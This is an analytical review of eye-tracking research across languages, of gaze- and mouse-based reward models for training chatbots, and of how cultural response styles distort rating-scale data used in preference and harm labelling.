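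There was also no evidence that the relationship was curved. Models that allowed a curve predicted gaze duration no better than linear models in any of the languages, though a test of this size could miss a slight curve.

The evidence for an effect of contextual entropy is much weaker. With the multilingual model, adding entropy to surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration in eight languages, but the improvement was statistically significant only in English, Greek and Turkish. Using entropy instead of surprisal usually made the predictions worse. The effect of entropy was significant when Wilcox and colleagues combined all the languages, so it may be real but small. Their conclusion that every prediction held "in every language tested" is too strong for the entropy hypothesis.

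De Varda and Marelli (2022), however, used the same corpus and found no significant effect of surprisal on gaze duration in four of 12 languages, including English. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the type of language model, which used the words after the target as well as those before it. This objection is convincing because a reader who has just reached a word has seen almost nothing of what follows. The missing effect in English also points to a problem with the method, since many earlier studies had found an effect in that language.

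Seven of the 11 languages are Indo-European, and Chinese and Hindi were not yet in the corpus. With that caveat, the link between surprisal and reading time is probably the best candidate for a universal in this literature. Readers can still spend different amounts of time on the same word because they have different expectations. After "dead in the", the word "water" might have a probability of one half (1 bit of surprisal) for a reader who knows the idiom and 1 in 1,000 (about 10 bits) for one who doesn't. At 2 to 4 ms per bit, the second reader would spend 18 to 36 ms longer on the word, even if both readers' minds work in the same way.

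### Reading in a second language

After reading in their first language, almost all MECO participants read 12 texts in English. *New Data on Text Reading in English as a Second Language* (Kuperman, Schroeder and colleagues) describes 661 readers from the second wave, including 50 native speakers in Southampton for comparison, which brings the total across both waves to 1,204. The researchers excluded people who had studied English as their main subject or had lived in an English-speaking country for more than six months, so the second-language readers are fairly typical students.

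The native speakers read faster than most of the other groups. They skipped more words, made fewer and shorter fixations, and reread less. German speakers came close to or surpassed them on some measures, but no second-language group differed from the rest as consistently as the native speakers did.

Comprehension varied much less. In 11 of the 16 groups, readers answered between 70% and 75% of the questions correctly. Across individuals, the correlations between comprehension and the eye-movement measures ranged in size from 0.03 to 0.35, so the strongest measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in comprehension. Someone who reads an English text slowly and rereads parts of it may understand it as well as someone who reads it quickly.

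Second-language readers' first language affects which English words take them longer to read, as Issam and colleagues showed using small language models. For each of 11 first languages, they trained one model on English alone and four on both English and that language, introducing English at a different stage in each. They checked which models' surprisal best predicted how long speakers of that language spent on each English word.

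The bilingual models predicted second-language reading better than the English-only models on every measure except first fixation duration. They had almost no advantage for native English readers, which suggests that the improvement is related to reading in a second language. Matching the model to the reader's first language also helped, except for first fixation duration. For gaze duration, surprisal from the matching model added significant information in 55% of comparisons, compared with 30% for models trained on another language. For total reading time, the figures were 77% and 64%.

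Script and proficiency both affected the result. When the reader's first language used the Latin alphabet, as English does, its influence already appeared in gaze duration. When the first language used another script, as Hindi, Russian and Chinese do, its influence appeared only in the late measures. One explanation is that familiar letters immediately bring to mind words from both languages. On the late measures, the bilingual models' advantage was greatest for readers who scored between 65% and 80% on an English vocabulary test and almost disappeared above 90%.

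All these gains are very small, and Issam and colleagues report the differences in explained variance in ten-thousandths. They also trained each model only once, so the details about script and proficiency need replication. The general finding that readers' first languages affect how they read English has more support, because earlier studies predicted readers' first languages from their eye movements over English text.

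Such traces can make test scores unfair. In *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*, Frenkel, Falah and colleagues (2026) used data from 1,265 second-language readers to examine a test of English that gives people higher scores the more their eye movements resemble those of the average native reader. In the MECO data, the best version of the score correlated at 0.54 with a vocabulary test, compared with 0.48 for reading speed alone.

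In one analysis of MECO, people whose first languages were more distant from English tended to get lower gaze scores than their vocabulary results would predict. Linguistic distance had a correlation of −0.18 with the part of the gaze score not explained by vocabulary. The effect is weak for any individual, but it shifts the scores of whole groups in one direction. The gaze score had an average reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfectly consistent, so collecting more gaze data from the same people would not remove the bias.

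Frenkel and colleagues corrected the scores by estimating how much each person's score would fall because of linguistic distance and adding that amount back. In the same analysis, the slope relating the unexplained part of the score to distance shrank from −0.52 to −0.02. It shrank only to −0.10 when the data used to estimate the correction contained nobody who shared the person's first language. The correction removed less of the bias when they judged the corrected scores against other English tests. It also assumes that the vocabulary test is fair. If the test favours speakers of languages that share many words with English, some bias remains.

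### Which measures carry over

Across quite different languages, studies have found that readers skip longer words less often and spend more time on less predictable words. First fixation duration also looks fairly stable, since language accounts for little of its variation and Issam and colleagues found no influence of the first language on it. This stability limits what the measure can reveal about opinions, because it mainly reflects how people recognise a word. The evidence comes mostly from university students reading encyclopedia-style texts in languages with a long written tradition, so these patterns can only provisionally be called universal.

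Skipping rates and the number of fixations depend heavily on the language and its script. Analysts cannot compare them across languages without adjusting for word length and, in Chinese, for word boundaries. Late measures, such as total reading time and rereading, depend strongly on proficiency, as does overall reading speed. This is a problem for developers, who would most want to use the late measures because they seem closest to what a reader thinks of a passage.

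Comparing each reader with their own average would remove much of the difference between fast and slow readers, but it would not remove effects on particular words. A reader who doesn't know "dead in the water" will still spend extra time on that phrase. To separate unfamiliarity from interest, a researcher could show the same person the same content in their first language, or record the gaze of people with similar backgrounds who have no reason to care about the answer.

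## Gaze and mouse movements as training signals

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press feedback buttons such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Everyone who reads an answer moves their eyes, and many also move a mouse, so these movements could supply more data from a wider range of people. They might also reveal opinions that people keep to themselves. For example, a rater who gives a blunt answer a 6 because the guidelines call for clear language might still stop and reread the rude part.

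### How GazeReward works

Recording readers' eye movements for thousands of answers would be slow and expensive. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues therefore built GazeReward, the reward model in *Seeing Eye to AI*, around models that predict how a person would read a text. From a prompt and an answer, these models estimate reading measures for each token (a word or part of a word). They tested two predictors. One estimates only total reading time, and the other also estimates first fixation duration, go-past time, the number of fixations and the share of readers who look at the word.

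A small neural network then converts the estimates into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in the format the reward model uses for text. A version called GazeConcat puts the gaze embeddings in front of the text, between two special markers. Another version, GazeAdd, adds each token's gaze embedding to its text embedding. The predictor stays fixed while the rest of the system trains on preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

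Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used two preference datasets. OASST1 comes from OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers around the world wrote and ranked chatbot conversations. HelpSteer2 is English-only and includes ratings of helpfulness. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score on pairs it had not seen in training. The "with gaze" columns give the best version for each model.

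| Base model | OASST1, no gaze | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, no gaze | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Picking the best version slightly overstates the benefit of gaze, but every version beat the model without it. The test sets were small (416 pairs for OASST1 and 364 for HelpSteer2), so Llama 3 8B's six-point gain on OASST1 amounts to about 25 pairs. The models without gaze were also weak, scoring little better than chance on HelpSteer2, and it is unclear whether gaze would help a strong reward model as much.

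Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and in left-to-right reading they take in much more on the right. The extended method therefore spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with the width of the spread in each direction learned during training. With Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, averaged over six training runs. The learned spread was usually wider towards later tokens, as it is in human readers, though it varied a lot between runs.

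### What simulated gaze leaves out

GazeReward predicts gaze from the same prompt and answer that the reward model already reads, so its gaze data contain nothing about the rater who chose between the answers. If a rater in Lagos and a rater in Osaka disagree about which answer is better, the predictor still produces the same eye movements for both. Simulated gaze therefore cannot supply the hidden context that pooled preference data lack.

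The gains must come from something else. The predictors learned from real readers which words tend to take longer to read, and this may help the reward model find the important parts of an answer. A less interesting possibility is that the reward model benefits from any summary of word length and frequency, which both strongly affect reading time. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward with the same model without gaze features. Comparing it with a model given word length and frequency instead would help separate these explanations.

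The predictors also learned from a narrow group of readers, through English datasets with between 12 and 84 readers each. According to *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior* (2021), the texts in three of these datasets were newspaper articles from *The Independent*, an Agatha Christie novel, and sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. None of these texts closely resembles a chatbot's answer. OASST1 covers 35 languages, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used only the English part because their predictors had been trained only on English.

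These limits are a further reason to doubt the paper's claim that eye-tracking avoids human biases, at least in GazeReward's case. The paper says elsewhere that the predictors' biases "inevitably reflect aspects of their training data", and it lists other languages as a topic for further research. A later review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025), also notes that gaze predictors may introduce bias and that English dominates the available eye-tracking data.

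A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Gaze may be less affected than ratings by guidelines or by a wish to please the researcher, because people have less control over their eyes than over the scores they enter. But a system only gains this advantage if it records the gaze of the people who are actually judging the answers.

### Recording people as they judge answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of answers to English prompts from OASST1 and chose the answer they preferred in each pair. The 360 prompts were divided into eight sets, with three readers per set. All the readers had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English. The paper does not report their first languages, so it cannot show whether native speakers and second-language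 readers behaved differently.

Readers spent longer on each word of the rejected answers. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two answers in a pair divided by the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. Positive values mean the measure was higher for rejected answers. Each reader judged only 30 of the 45 prompts in a set, so the "three readers" columns cover the 107 pairs read by all three people assigned to a set. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

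| Measure per word | Real gaze, all pairs | Real gaze, three readers | Simulated gaze, all pairs | Simulated gaze, three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20* | 0.26* | 0.12* | 0.09 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18* | 0.20* | 0.22* | 0.19 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17* | 0.25* | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A d of 0.2 is a small effect. If the differences follow a bell curve, always guessing that readers rejected the answer they spent more time per word on would be right a little less than 60% of the time. Word length probably doesn't explain the effect, because the chosen answers had slightly longer words, which should have made them slower to read.

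The simulated gaze came from one of the two predictors in GazeReward. For the pairs that all three people read, it showed no significant differences between chosen and rejected answers. The smaller number of pairs explains some of this, since first fixation duration only just missed significance. But the difference in total reading time was about a third of its size in the real data, and the difference in fixations almost disappeared. The predictor therefore seems to miss much of what distinguished rejected answers for real readers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the predictor not being trained on data from people judging chatbot answers.

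A more serious difficulty in interpreting the real data is that "rejected" means rejected by the original OpenAssistant volunteers, and the 24 readers agreed with the volunteers' choice in only 58% of trials. Agreement was similar, at 59%, for the pairs that all three people read. The study thus compares the readers' eye movements with the volunteers' opinions. The longer reading times could reflect clumsy writing that slowed everyone down, including any readers who preferred that answer.

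### Webcams and mice

Chang and colleagues linked each person's movements to that person's choices and collected the data outside a laboratory. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 59 after quality checks. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked chatbots questions and judged the answers. About ten times a second, the website recorded their mouse positions and their gaze, which was estimated from webcam video. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks. In 695 of them, workers chose between two answers shown side by side.

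Capable models wrote the answers, and the workers didn't know the topics well, so their preferences were hard to predict from the text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed correctly 53% of the time, and reward models trained on the text reached about 55%. Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on measures such as how long each worker looked at each answer and how far they read.

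| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only (a standard reward model) | 55% |
| Text length and gaze | 61% |
| Text length and mouse | 63% |
| Text length, gaze and mouse | 64% |

This is better evidence for behavioural signals than GazeReward offers, because the recordings contain information about the person that the text does not. The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measures by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every measure included, accuracy was 61%. They also describe dividing the data by question rather than by worker, so the test does not show how well the model would predict new people's choices.

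Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average score rose by 0.12 points with predictions from the text-based reward model and by 0.35 points with the mouse-based predictions. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19 points, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the models were learning from noise in the webcam data.

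The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Ordinary users would get no such instruction, so their mouse movements might be less informative.

The workers answered questions about their background, but the paper gives no breakdown of their countries or first languages, so readers cannot check whether the same movements meant the same thing for different groups. Twenty-seven people completed 80% of the tasks, so the data mostly reflect their habits.

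### Whether more time means approval

The two studies seem to conflict on whether spending longer on an answer is a sign of preference. In IFLLM, workers tended to spend more time on the answers they preferred, while in OASST-ETC, readers spent more time per word on the answers that the volunteers had rejected.

Both findings can be true because preferred answers are often longer. In OASST-ETC, the chosen answers had far more words than the rejected ones. The following invented numbers show how the two measures can give opposite results for the same reader.

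| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 80 | 50 |
| Total time | 24 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Time per word | 300 ms | 350 ms |

If slow reading is treated as interest, the time per word would suggest that the reader preferred the shorter answer, although the total time suggests the longer one. A developer therefore cannot decide in advance that attention is good or bad. The system has to learn what each measure means from people's explicit choices, which again raises the question of whose choices to use. A rule learned from one group may fail for another that reads differently, even if both like the same answers.

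### Applying a rule from English to other languages

No gaze-based reward model seems to have a published test in a language other than English, though one may exist. The results of such a test must therefore be inferred from studies of reading.

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cognitive Processing Complexity* (Pouw, Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2023) compares translations of a sentence about the Roman god Janus. The English version has 14 words averaging 4.6 characters, and the Finnish version has 10 words averaging 6.8. Liversedge and colleagues found that people read matched sentences at similar speeds in English, Finnish and Chinese, so we can reasonably assume that an English reader and a Finnish reader take the same time to read the sentence in their own language. If both take 3.5 seconds, the English reader averages 250 ms per word and the Finnish reader averages 350 ms.

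Now suppose a system has learned from English readers that people usually spend less than 275 ms per word (an invented threshold) on answers they like and more on answers they dislike. It would classify the sentence as disliked by the Finnish reader, when the time per word is higher only because the sentence has fewer, longer words.

The best reply to this example is that Bradley-Terry training of reward models uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If both answers are in Finnish, an error that adds the same amount to each score cancels out. I think this reply is largely right, so simple differences in reading speed between languages are less of a threat than they first appear.

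But the error doesn't cancel when the two answers differ in word length. Suppose a Finnish reader likes two answers equally and spends 25.2 seconds on each. One has 84 words, and the other conveys the same content in 70 longer words. The reader spends 300 ms per word on the first and 360 on the second, so the English rule favours the first. An assistant trained on many such comparisons might learn to avoid long Finnish words needlessly. The error also remains when one answer is in Finnish and the other in English, or when a developer uses a single answer's score to decide whether to keep it.

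GazeReward adds a further complication because it works with tokens. Language models trained mostly on English tend to split words in other languages into more pieces. If the English sentence became 16 tokens and the Finnish one 25 (again, invented numbers), the time per token would be 219 ms in English and 140 ms in Finnish. The Finnish sentence would then seem to get less attention instead of more. Even the direction of the error is hard to predict without knowing how the software divides the text.

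An unfamiliar idiom such as "dead in the water" can hold second-language readers' gaze whatever they think of the answer. They might compare the blunt verdict on the business plan with a softer one in plain words. If a model has learned from IFLLM that people spend more time on the answer they like, it could then record a preference for bluntness. The error does not cancel here, because only one answer contains the idiom.

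### What might transfer

Pouw and colleagues come closest to a direct test, although they studied a gaze predictor, not a reward model. They trained a multilingual language model to predict gaze, using data from 14 English speakers reading a novel. They then tested it, without further training, on sentences in the 13 languages of the first wave of MECO, the multilingual reading corpus.

The model accounted for between 60% and 80% of the variation in total fixation time across sentences in every language. It therefore predicted fairly well which sentences would take longer to read, even in languages that had no gaze data in its training set. This was partly because it had learned that longer sentences take more time to read, which is true in every language.

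Its estimates of the actual times were much less reliable. They were fairly accurate for Estonian and Turkish but consistently too high for Korean and English. The training data were also in English, so the error for English suggests that differences between a novel and an encyclopedia, or between two groups of readers, can matter as much as a difference in language. GazeReward may have the same problem when it applies predictors trained on novels and news to chatbot answers.

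A reward model compares answers, so predicting relative reading times matters more than predicting exact ones. These results are therefore somewhat encouraging for simulated gaze in other languages. However, Pouw and colleagues measured whole sentences, whereas GazeReward needs estimates for individual tokens. Their model was also worst at predicting how long readers spend looking back over a sentence, which may be one of the better signs that something confused or bothered them. Even a predictor that worked equally well in 13 languages would still describe how people read, which is only loosely related to which answer they want.

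Mouse movements depend less on how the brain recognises words, but a great deal on the screen. Chang and colleagues found that gaze and mouse positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, which workers had to scroll through, but only weakly for short ones. Chinese text takes up less space than an English translation, so an answer that needs scrolling in English might fit in the box in Chinese. The Chinese reader's mouse movements would then reveal less, even if both readers had the same opinion. Phone users have no mouse, so a system that relies on mouse data would leave out many people in countries where phones are the main way to get online.

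Page layout could matter as well. Workers in IFLLM read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. People who read Arabic or Hebrew might start on the right and show the opposite pattern, which a model trained on left-to-right readers could misclassify as a preference.

Researchers already have most of what they need to test gaze-based reward models in other languages. OASST1 contains ranked answers in many languages, including the ones that GazeReward left out. Gaze predictors also exist for several languages. *Zero Shot Crosslingual Eye-Tracking Data Prediction using Multilingual Transformer Models* (2022) describes a competition to predict eye movements in Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Hindi and Russian. A first experiment could train GazeReward on English answers with a multilingual predictor, test it on Russian answers, and compare it with a version that receives only word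 lengths. Testing whether real gaze carries over across languages would take more work, because researchers would have to record people in several countries judging answers in their own language.

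## How people in different countries use rating scales

Explicit judgements often take the form of ratings. Survey researchers have long doubted that a 5 means the same thing in every country, which is what anyone who pools ratings across countries assumes. The polling company Ipsos warns in *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (2026) that cultural habits in how people answer can seriously undermine the conclusions of global surveys, whatever company or industry people are rating.

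### Response styles

Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, describe three common response styles:

- Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements in general.
- Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the highest and lowest points.
- Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle of the scale.

Researchers usually measure these styles by counting the share of a person's answers that fit each one. Suppose someone answers ten questions with 7, 7, 6, 4, 4, 5, 1, 7, 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six answers express agreement, so the person scores 60% for acquiescence. Four are at an end of the scale, which gives 40% for extreme responding, and two are at the midpoint, which gives 20% for midpoint responding.

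The weakness of this method is that the person may really agree with six of the statements. Asking about many unrelated topics makes this less likely. *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) also found that countries differed in much the same way on factual questions, where opinions should matter far less.

### Comparisons between countries

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analysed how 5,162 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 questions about school and daily life, each with a 7-point scale. The table shows how many times the average student chose each part of the scale.

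| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Either end (1 or 7) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of the scale more often than students in the United States and Canada. American students chose the ends more often than the other three groups, which used them about equally often, so the results don't show a simple contrast between East and West.

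Chen and colleagues then checked whether these habits had distorted the comparisons of average ratings. They merged the three points on each side of the scale, which removes the distinction between mild and extreme answers, and in a second analysis they also dropped the midpoint answers. Japan and the United States differed significantly on 47 questions in the original analysis, and on 46 and 47 in the two reanalyses. For Canada and the United States, the number fell from 27 to 16. Response styles therefore mattered most where the two groups' opinions were already similar, so small differences between countries are less trustworthy than large ones.

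Johnson and colleagues (2005) tried to explain the differences using responses from about 18,000 employees in 19 countries. Extreme responding, or choosing the ends of the scale, was more common in countries where people accept large inequalities of power (high power distance) and in countries that put more weight on competition and achievement. Acquiescence, or agreeing with statements regardless of their content, was less common in individualistic countries.

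*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a 2006 mail survey of 26 countries. Japan had the lowest acquiescence (the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content) and the most midpoint responding. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint, while those in India and Malaysia showed nearly the opposite pattern. People in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than people in northern and western Europe.

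In both surveys, extreme responding was more common in countries with high power distance, and acquiescence was more common in collectivist countries. But Harzing found more acquiescence in countries with high power distance, while Johnson and colleagues found less. A developer therefore can't safely predict how raters will use a scale from their country's cultural profile. Such conflicts may arise because response styles change with the question. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between nationalities were not stable when the format changed.

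Rating words also differ in strength between languages. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which people expressed the strength of such words as numbers. English speakers put "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while Japanese speakers put the equivalent words at 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who withholds the word for "good" may thus have the same opinion as an English speaker who uses it. Harzing's 2006 survey also found that people with better English gave more extreme and fewer neutral answers, perhaps because people who are unsure of the language prefer neutral ones. A cautious 4 from a second-language rater could therefore reflect how they process the language rather than a mild opinion.

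### The reference-group effect

People may also rate things against the standards of their own society. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect and illustrate it with height. If men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another, a man of 175 cm in the first will feel rather tall and a man of 180 cm in the second will feel rather short. Their answers to "Are you tall?" would rank the shorter man as taller. Unlike a response style, this effect depends on what the question is about, and it grows with the real difference between the countries.

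Heine and colleagues studied how people rate their own collectivism, the tendency to put their group's goals before their own. Experts on the two regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but self-ratings did not show this. The expected difference became clearer when the researchers changed the group that people compared themselves with. Self-ratings also differed more between people from different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who presumably share more of their standards, than between people living in different countries.

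Other evidence is mixed. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008) reports that countries' average self-ratings of conscientiousness were unrelated to behavioural and demographic indicators of it. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, say their earlier test found only modest support for a reference-group effect. Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, used two international surveys that asked people to rate their social and economic status. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, these ratings should be unrelated to national wealth, but people in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that a label such as "upper class" means the same everywhere. Their evidence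 doesn't quite establish this, because a partly local standard would shrink the gap in ratings between rich and poor countries without closing it. The finding also may not extend to ratings of bluntness, since most people have some idea of how rich their country is but probably know much less about how bluntly strangers abroad talk to each other.

Ratings that reflect a local standard aren't always errors in an assistant's training data. If people in a country where plain speech is normal don't find "The pricing is dead in the water" rude, a developer needs their low rudeness rating to serve them well. The rating becomes misleading when the developer treats it as a measurement of the sentence itself and applies it to readers elsewhere.

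### How a cut-off turns style into disagreement

A simple model describes how these habits affect the numbers:

rating = group shift + group stretch × true judgement + noise

For example, raters might score harm on a scale from 1 to 7. A rater's true judgement is 0 if they find an answer borderline, positive if they find it harmful and negative if they find it harmless. The shift is the group's rating of a borderline answer. The stretch is the number of points its ratings move when the true judgement moves by one. Acquiescence raises the shift if raters respond to the statement "This answer is harmful". Extreme responding raises the stretch, and midpoint responding lowers it. The noise covers lapses of attention and anything else that varies from one rating to the next.

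Suppose people in countries A and B judge ten answers identically, but country A has a shift of 4 and a stretch of 1, while country B has a shift of 3.5 and a stretch of 0.5. With enough raters, the noise averages out, leaving these invented ratings.

| True judgement | Number of answers | Average rating in A | Average rating in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
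| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

If a developer labels an answer harmful when its average rating is 4 or above, five of the ten answers (50%) are labelled harmful in A but only three (30%) in B. Anyone comparing these rates would think that people in A were stricter, although the two countries agree on every answer. The average over all ten answers differs much less, at 3.70 in A and 3.35 in B. Chen and colleagues compared averages and did not test labels based on a cut-off, so their results are less reassuring for developers who use such labels.

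The effect of each habit depends on the cut-off. If B had the same shift as A and kept its stretch of 0.5, a cut-off of 4 would classify five answers as harmful in each country, while a cut-off of 5 would classify three as harmful in A and one in B.

### Corrections and what they can erase

A common correction, called centring, is to subtract each rater's average from all of that rater's scores, which removes the shift. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rater's scores also removes the stretch. In the example, the two steps together would correctly give A and B identical scores.

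People in a hypothetical country C use the scale exactly as people in A do but find every answer one unit more harmful. They would rate eight of the ten answers at 4 or above. Centring would make their scores identical to A's and erase a real difference in values. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether this has happened, because people who share A's judgements but have a shift of 5 would give the same ratings as people in C.

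Harzing and colleagues warn that standardising scores may remove true differences between countries. They recommend it only for questionnaires that cover many different subjects, where a high average is more likely to reflect a habit of giving high scores. Harm ratings are close to the worst case, since raters answer the same question about one example after another and their average may reflect their opinion about harm. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) raises the deeper objection that response styles are themselves meaningful. It links countries' response styles to measures of personality such as competitiveness, and concludes that the styles are culturally influenced ways of amplifying or moderating a response.

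Anchoring vignettes help researchers detect differences in how people use rating scales. Every rater judges the same short descriptions, so differences in the ratings can't come from differences in the things described. Mõttus and colleagues asked 2,965 students in 20 countries to rate their own conscientiousness and that of 30 invented people. Researchers had been puzzled that people in richer countries tended to rate themselves as less conscientious. In this study, the correlation between self-ratings and national income per person was −0.71. After they removed the part of the self-ratings predicted by each sample's response style on the vignettes, the correlation shrank to −0.33. In the adjusted ranking of the 22 samples, Hong Kong rose 11 places and Malaysia fell seven.

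Hong Kong had the lowest rate of extreme responding and Changchun, also in China, had the highest, so a single correction for a whole country could be badly wrong. The change in the ranking is also hard to interpret because extreme responding was generally less common in richer countries, and subtracting its effect would remove some of any real difference that goes with wealth.

Vignettes can correct for differences in scale use only if raters agree on how bad the case in each vignette is. Raters in two countries may score an insult against a religious figure differently because they disagree about how bad it is, and a correction based on that vignette would mistake their disagreement for a difference in how they use the scale. A safer choice is a case on which nearly everyone agrees. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gave raters two such examples for a scale from 0 to 100, with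 a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. These examples fix the ends of the scale, but raters can still use the middle differently.

Researchers can also test for measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions works the same way in every group. The tests need several questions about one underlying quality. Researchers usually check first whether the same questions go together in each group, then whether a given increase in the quality changes the answers to each question by the same amount in each group, and finally whether people from different groups with the same level of the quality give the same average answer to each question. All three must hold before researchers can confidently compare the groups' averages.

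The tests can reveal problems that centring would miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so asking the same question twice would not reveal the difference. But if a habit of agreeing raises the ratings on every question equally, the tests cannot distinguish it from a genuinely higher opinion. They are also of little use for a dataset that records only one overall score per answer.

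### Choosing between two answers

The model shows why asking raters to choose between two answers removes only part of the problem. The difference between one rater's scores for two answers is

rating 1 − rating 2 = stretch × (judgement 1 − judgement 2) + noise

The shift has cancelled out. The stretch is positive, so apart from noise it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Raters in countries A, B and C would all choose the same answer from any pair in the example.

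Harzing and colleagues tested longer rating scales and ranking with 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. Moving from a 5-point to a 7-point scale reduced midpoint answers from 21.2% to 13.2% and narrowed the differences between countries, but it had much less effect on differences in acquiescence. The MBA students also read short accounts of problems at work and ranked their three favourite solutions out of seven. Countries that an earlier study had classified as culturally similar grouped together more clearly on these rankings than on the ratings. Harzing and colleagues conclude that ranking is generally better. Ranking eliminates the usual response styles by design, because nobody can agree with everything or put every solution in the middle. The clearer grouping is weaker evidence for ranking, because the ranked and rated questions were about different subjects.

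C's raters find every answer more harmful than A's raters do, but the same cancellation hides this difference because both groups make identical choices. A choice between two answers can show which is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so a developer deciding what an assistant should refuse still needs some judgements of single answers.

Response styles also affect comparisons if the developer asks how much better the chosen answer is. Suppose equal numbers of raters in two countries compare a direct answer with a deferential one. Raters in the first country prefer the direct answer by 1 unit and record a preference of 1. Raters in the second prefer the deferential answer by 1.5 units but record only half of that, 0.75. The true preferences favour deference by 0.25 on average, but the recorded scores favour directness by 0.125. A reward model trained to match the average score would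 learn the wrong preference. Dividing each rater's scores by their typical size would remove the difference in how raters use the scale, but it would also remove real differences in how much people care.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Another way to clean up ratings is to drop raters whose answers seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 raters in the United States each judged the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, so the study does not compare cultures.

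Some of the variation in ratings is clearly noise. One rater scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In a different dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

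To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater they calculated

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's ratings

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five at a time and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (about 11%) compared with the full pool, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 out of 150.

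According to the abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. In the appendix, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters, with the more consistent half giving higher harm ratings. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half that gap.

These effects are still substantial, but the filter may remove more than noise. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 90 or more looks consistent, while one who scores questions about prevention low and requests for methods high looks inconsistent, but may be reading more carefully. Because the raters labelled inconsistent were also more permissive, dropping them could replace a real difference of opinion with the views of the stricter half.

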